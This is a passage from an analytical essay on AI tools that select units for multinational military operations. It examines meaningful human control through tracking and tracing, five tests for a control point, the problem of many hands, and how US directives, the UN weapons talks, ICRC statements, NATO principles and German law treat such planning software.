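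Scale AI also envisions "living plans" that update themselves as conditions change. A commander would then need to approve a specific version. If he approves the 19-point plan at 10:00 and the system replaces the engineer company at noon, his approval shouldn't carry over to a replacement he has never considered. The same applies to national consent, which covers a particular unit on particular terms.

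### No public example of automatic selection

No public document appears to show a fielded tool selecting multinational forces by itself. The published accounts of Maven and Thunderforge describe help with planning in general terms, which does not establish that either tool selects forces automatically. The US Joint Staff's ORION is the closest tool in subject matter. According to DefenseScoop, it gives planners a comprehensive view of what American forces can do. That is a much narrower task than choosing among units from 32 governments.

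NATO may be working on the combination of methods that force selection would need. *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a conference presentation by the chief data officer at SACEUR's headquarters, includes workflows that combine AI with operations research, the field that supplies solvers. But that combination has many other uses, and classified tools could exist without any public trace.

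### Faster staffs or lost judgement?

Supporters of these tools emphasise how much work staffs do by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, point out that an American corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. They think similar gains are possible elsewhere, for example in resupplying artillery or planning daily air sorties, which now takes 72 hours, though the tools they propose do not yet exist. They expect new risks, but believe that staffs could work faster and with fewer people while maintaining quality and human judgement.

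By their account, the main obstacle is access to data, because individual units keep much of it in slides and homemade spreadsheets. This strengthens the case for language models, which can extract information from such files. It also makes it more important to review the constraints they extract, since a model working from hundreds of untidy files has many chances to misread one. In a coalition, the files would also be in several languages and under several sets of secrecy rules.

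Early experience has been mixed. Mitchell reported in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (November 2026) that some early results in the American services "haven't lived up to the hype".

The worry about judgement would remain even if the tools worked well. In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, argues that intelligence (gathering information and reasoning from it) is different from judgement, and that judgement matters more as machine intelligence becomes abundant. AI can influence how a staff interprets its purpose and which alternatives it considers, as well as how quickly it works. Smith leaves open whether a machine might one day exercise judgement.

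Scale AI warns of "wrong influence" as well as wrong answers, meaning that a recommendation can shorten deliberation or draw attention away from something important. In force planning, a fluent draft might lead the staff to argue about which engineers to send when the commander should be asking whether the operation needs a night patrol at all. Scale AI's remedies include testing whole workflows and using operators' overrides to improve the models. Using overrides this way needs care, because planners sometimes override good selections, and a model that learns from those overrides will repeat the mistake.

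How much judgement a staff loses probably depends on how it uses the time it saves. Suppose mission analysis used to take ten hours and now takes 36% less time. The staff could spend the 3.6 hours saved checking 80 caveats against their sources, at nearly three minutes each, or issue the plan that much earlier. In a crisis, a commander will be tempted to issue the plan earlier, which will sometimes be the right choice.

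A planner who writes the requirements herself learns why each one is there, and she may gradually lose that knowledge if she only corrects a model's draft. There is little evidence on this yet. The Army Research Laboratory plans to study how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of planning staffs and which skills planners will need. A headquarters could test for this loss by asking planners, before they open the model's table, which national restrictions are likely to affect the plan, and checking whether their answers get worse over a year.

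## When does the power to override amount to meaningful human control?

A planner who only corrects a language model's draft can still overrule every line, but may no longer know enough to do so well. People who debate autonomous weapons have worried for over a decade about this gap between formal power and real control. Their standard is meaningful human control, which requires that people have enough knowledge, time and power over a system to be responsible for its results.

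The British campaign group Article 36 brought the term "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Supporters of the concept argue that having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a prompt appears on a screen is involved in the attack but hardly controls it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. In force planning, such a gap could open if engineers arrived without their bridges and the analyst blamed the database, the nation blamed the staff and the commander blamed the tool.

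### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical account comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is that person's own. For a machine, this becomes two conditions:

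- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible.

A tool could satisfy both conditions while selecting units automatically, without a person approving every output. Requiring approval on every line would not guarantee that a tool met either condition.

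One can check tracking by changing a reason and seeing whether the plan changes. In the six-unit example, lifting nation B's ban on night patrols changes which units go, so the plan tracks nation B's wishes. It doesn't track the state of nation C's bridging equipment, because nobody has entered that information. LaCaille's model failed differently, by leaving a high-ranked mission unfilled in order to fill several lower-ranked ones.

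In a coalition, the reasons also conflict, so it helps to ask whether the program weighs each reason by the authority of whoever gave it. Nation B's ban should be decisive for its own troops, while an analyst's preference should give way to the commander's.

Tracing is harder to satisfy because the relevant knowledge is split among several people. The analyst knows how the solver works, the commander knows what the operation is for, and nation C's liaison officer knows about the equipment. The signature on the plan identifies the commander, but he may not understand why the program chose these units. The software's designer probably couldn't supply that understanding, since she has never seen the operation.

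### Five tests for a control point

These conditions apply to a whole system. For a single control point, they suggest five questions:

- **Information:** does the person see the facts that matter to the choice, including any options the tool has removed?
- **Time:** can she examine them before the decision takes effect?
- **Skill:** can she recognise a bad option and roughly predict what her change will do?
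- **Authority:** is she allowed to make the change?
- **Effect:** does the plan depend on what she does?

Information, time and skill give the person who can override the understanding that tracing requires. Authority makes it fair to hold her responsible. Her override must also take effect, which is the tracking condition applied to her own decision.

A strong result on one test doesn't make up for failing another. For example, a commander with complete authority but no time controls very little. The commander doesn't have to know everything himself, and may pass all five tests with the help of the analyst and the liaison officer if he can question them before he decides.

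A headquarters can check whether a decision affects the result by solving the problem again with the opposite decision. In the six-unit example, doubling the engineers' scores would not change which units go. Planting errors, as in the exercise proposed for testing reviewers, would give some evidence of the reviewers' skill.

### Weights, approval and consent

The control points described earlier do very differently on these tests. Here is how three of them would typically fare:

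| Test | Setting weights | Final approval | A capital's consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The guidance, but often no plan yet | A summary of the plan | Full on its own unit, little on the others |
| Time | Usually hours or days | Often minutes | Often a day or more |
| Skill | Knows the model better than the operation | Knows the operation better than the model | Knows the unit and the politics at home |
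| Authority | Delegated by the commander | Full within the headquarters | Full over its own unit |
| Effect | Anything from no change to a different plan | Releases or stops the plan | Adds or removes a unit, and may move others |

The main weakness in setting weights is that the analyst may have no draft plan to show how a weight will affect the result. Running the program at several weights helps by showing where the plan changes. In the six-unit example, the staff could tell the commander, "If engineers count more than three times as much as they do now, you get better engineers and no night patrols." He can accept or reject that trade-off without knowing any mathematics, so the weight is chosen by someone who understands its consequence.

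A commander who approves a plan has no time to control the individual matches, but he might have real control over one question, such as whether to start the operation without night patrols. He has that control only if the summary shows the gap and the staff have a second plan ready that fills it. If there is no second plan and the ships sail tomorrow, he can only accept the gap or cancel the operation. It is therefore better to say what his approval controls than to say that he controls "the plan".

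A capital's consent seems to be the strongest case, because nobody at headquarters can reverse a refusal, but a refusal can also settle questions the capital was never asked. Suppose that nation C declines to send its engineers. The program then fills nation A's one place with engineers, because they score more than its infantry. The resulting plan, A-engineers and B-helicopter, scores 15 points and has no night patrols. Nation C's refusal has ended the patrols, although headquarters asked it only about an engineer company.

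Consent can also stop matching the plan when another nation's part changes. Nation C might agree to send its engineers because the plan has nation A's infantry guarding the roads at night. If nation A then pulls out, the program still sends nation C's engineers, but without night patrols. Nation C's consent is formally valid, but it agreed to a safer operation. A request for consent should therefore list the other parts of the plan that the unit depends on, and the staff should ask again if one of them changes.

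### Who answers for the whole selection?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a result, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for it. Take the plan without night patrols after nation C's refusal. Four parties could each have kept the patrols:

| Who decided | What they decided | Plan if they had decided otherwise |
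|---|---|---|
| Nation A | To send only one unit | 21 points, with patrols and engineers |
| Nation B | To ban night patrols | 24 points, with patrols and engineers |
| Nation C | To keep its engineers at home | 19 points, with patrols and engineers |
| The headquarters | To let the patrol requirement stay empty | 14 points, with patrols but no engineers |

Each of them may have had a good reason, and none chose to abandon the patrols. A perfect record of overrides would show who made each decision, but not who accepted their combined effect.

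Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, welcomed draft wording under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. It added that chains of command and control must always be human. That rules out blaming the solver but doesn't settle which of these four parties should answer for the missing patrols.

They could share the responsibility, since each of them contributed, but then nobody would have a particular reason to look at the whole plan before orders go out. The alternative is to make one officer responsible for the selection. He would sign a short statement of which requirements are unfilled, which decisions caused each gap, and whether the people who made those decisions knew the effect. The operational commander is the natural candidate because he has to run the mission with whatever arrives.

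It would be unfair to hold the owner responsible for nation B's caveat, which he can't change. But he can answer for whether nation C knew, before it refused, that the patrols depended on its engineers. If he were blamed for things he can't change, he would become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he barely controlled. Secret caveats make the owner's job harder, since he may have to explain a gap whose cause he isn't allowed to know.

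Being accountable for the selection is also different from being legally guilty. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch think tank, warns that some new writing on military AI uses "command responsibility" differently from international criminal law. In that law, the term means that a commander can be guilty if he fails to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes. Sending the wrong engineer company is usually not a crime, so the accountable person would answer to his superiors and the contributing governments rather than to a court.

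### Is choosing units too far from the use of force?

Campaigners developed the standard of meaningful human control for weapons, and there is a reasonable case for limiting it to them. Planners usually choose units well before anyone fires. Afterwards a government consents, a commander assigns a task and a soldier decides, under rules of engagement, whether to shoot. Any of them can refuse. If the standard covered everything that affects the use of force, it would also cover recruiting soldiers and buying lorries, and it might become too vague to restrain the use of weapons. Unlike a shot, a poor choice of unit can also be reversed, because a headquarters can replace the unit, though with some difficulty.

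Others would reply that the selection determines much of what the soldier can decide. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, finds that AI decision support in war is now concentrated upstream of the use of force, in planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks.

If a base comes under fire from a house, a battalion with small drones can look inside before it responds, while a battalion with only mortars must fire blind, hold its fire or withdraw. Battalions may also have different rules on the use of force. The German troops in Afghanistan who could use lethal force only against an attack under way or imminent would have had fewer choices than some of their allies. If the program replaces one battalion with another because the second scores half a point higher, the swap may change who gets hurt months later.

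Writing about software that nominates targets, Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a government can ban or restrict a physical weapon, but that "a judgment folded into a process" is much harder to regulate. He also explains that in British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike might still split a coalition, for example.

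In force planning too, whether we could do something is a separate question from whether we should. A plan may meet every hard constraint, but it may still be unwise to send a former colonial power's infantry to police its old colony. Unless someone has turned that concern into a constraint or a score, only a person reading the plan will raise it. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which judgements humans should keep making. He is writing about targeting, which is much closer to the use of force than force planning is, so his argument only partly supports the wider standard.

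The later human decisions protect people against a wrongful shot, but they can't restore an option that the selection removed. A soldier can decide not to fire a mortar but can't use a drone that nobody sent. Some harm doesn't involve a weapon. When Bang chose the relief plan that reopened a road, for example, he shifted expected deaths from one host nation to two others. Someone ought to answer for a choice like that, even when it is far from any use of force.

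It seems sensible to apply the tests more strictly to requirements with more serious consequences. Nobody needs to show meaningful control over the choice of a laundry unit, but a named person should pass all five tests for requirements that determine which weapons, rules of engagement or medical care will be available. The staff would have to sort the requirements into these groups, and a commander should check the sorting, because a serious requirement in the wrong group would get too little attention.

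### Rules that cover only weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets current American policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a 2012 version and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. The directive doesn't use the term "meaningful human control". It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows the degree of control to vary with the weapon and the situation. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A program that matches engineer companies to requirements neither selects nor engages targets, so the directive doesn't cover it.

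On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new text by early December. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing definitions.

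*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes that the definition include software that commands weapons. It is unclear whether this would cover force planning. The proposed definition still depends on selecting and engaging targets, which a force planning tool doesn't do. But the paper also says that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Choosing an artillery battery can lead to destruction, so on a literal reading the tool would be included. The paper's examples are all about directing weapons in battle, which suggests that the proposal isn't meant to cover force planning.

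The memorandum itself may matter more for planning tools. According to CSIS, it places accountability at every level of command and requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. That requirement applies to the AI systems themselves as well as to the munitions they direct.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, also leave out force planning. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the convention's group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fits this description if an operator has set the target's parameters.

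The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and their chair presented it at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements include human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. Austria complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes at the last minute.

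According to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated before the report's adoption that the group understood its description to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have selected themselves, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses.

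The same distinction is useful in force planning. A planner who pins nation A's engineers has chosen the unit, but one who asks for "an engineer company by day 15" has described a category and left the choice to the program. If the program picks a unit she has never heard of, it would be odd to say she selected it.

States still disagree about how much the words "control and human judgment" require. Turkey put on record that the words set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

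The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate, although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The experts will instead work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledges that people might see the glass as half empty.

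The Red Cross's treaty proposals also cover only weapons. In August 2026, the Red Cross asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026).

### Rules that reach planning

The ICRC has taken a broader view in other statements. Its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* counts decision support and logistics as military AI. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*, it urges states to preserve human control and judgement in all decisions that put at risk the life and dignity of people affected by armed conflict. That would include at least some decisions about which units to use. Three days after the UN conference ended, the ICRC's president told the Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put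 hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric 2026, *No weapon, technology or method of war*).

These are appeals to governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross is more specific about existing law. It argues in a submission to the UN that people must determine whether the attacks they "plan, decide upon or execute" are lawful, and that this doesn't rule out using decision-support tools. Matching a battalion to a requirement is not normally planning an attack, so this legal duty falls mostly on the officers who use the battalion later.

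NATO's six principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted with their AI strategy in October 2021, cover AI in defence generally. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Responsibility and traceability come close to the tracing condition. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which is less useful in force planning because switching off the program leaves the plan in place.

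The principles are political commitments, and none specifies how much time or information a reviewer needs. It is also unclear whether they apply to an ordinary solver, which many people wouldn't call AI even though it makes the same selection. The European Union's AI Act doesn't settle these questions either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

Parliamentary mandates are legally binding, but they regulate the deployment, not the software. Under Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act of 2005, the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send forces on an armed operation abroad. The government's request must state the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but can't amend it, and it can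 withdraw its consent later. In an emergency, the government may act first and seek consent afterwards.

The law explicitly exempts planning and preparation. A program can therefore select a German battalion without a vote, although the battalion can't leave for an armed operation until the Bundestag agrees. On the five tests, the Bundestag has authority over the German contribution, its vote changes the result, and it usually has time outside an emergency. But it may lack information about the rest of the plan. The law doesn't require the government to explain what the coalition would lose without the German battalion, so members who want to know have to ask before they vote.
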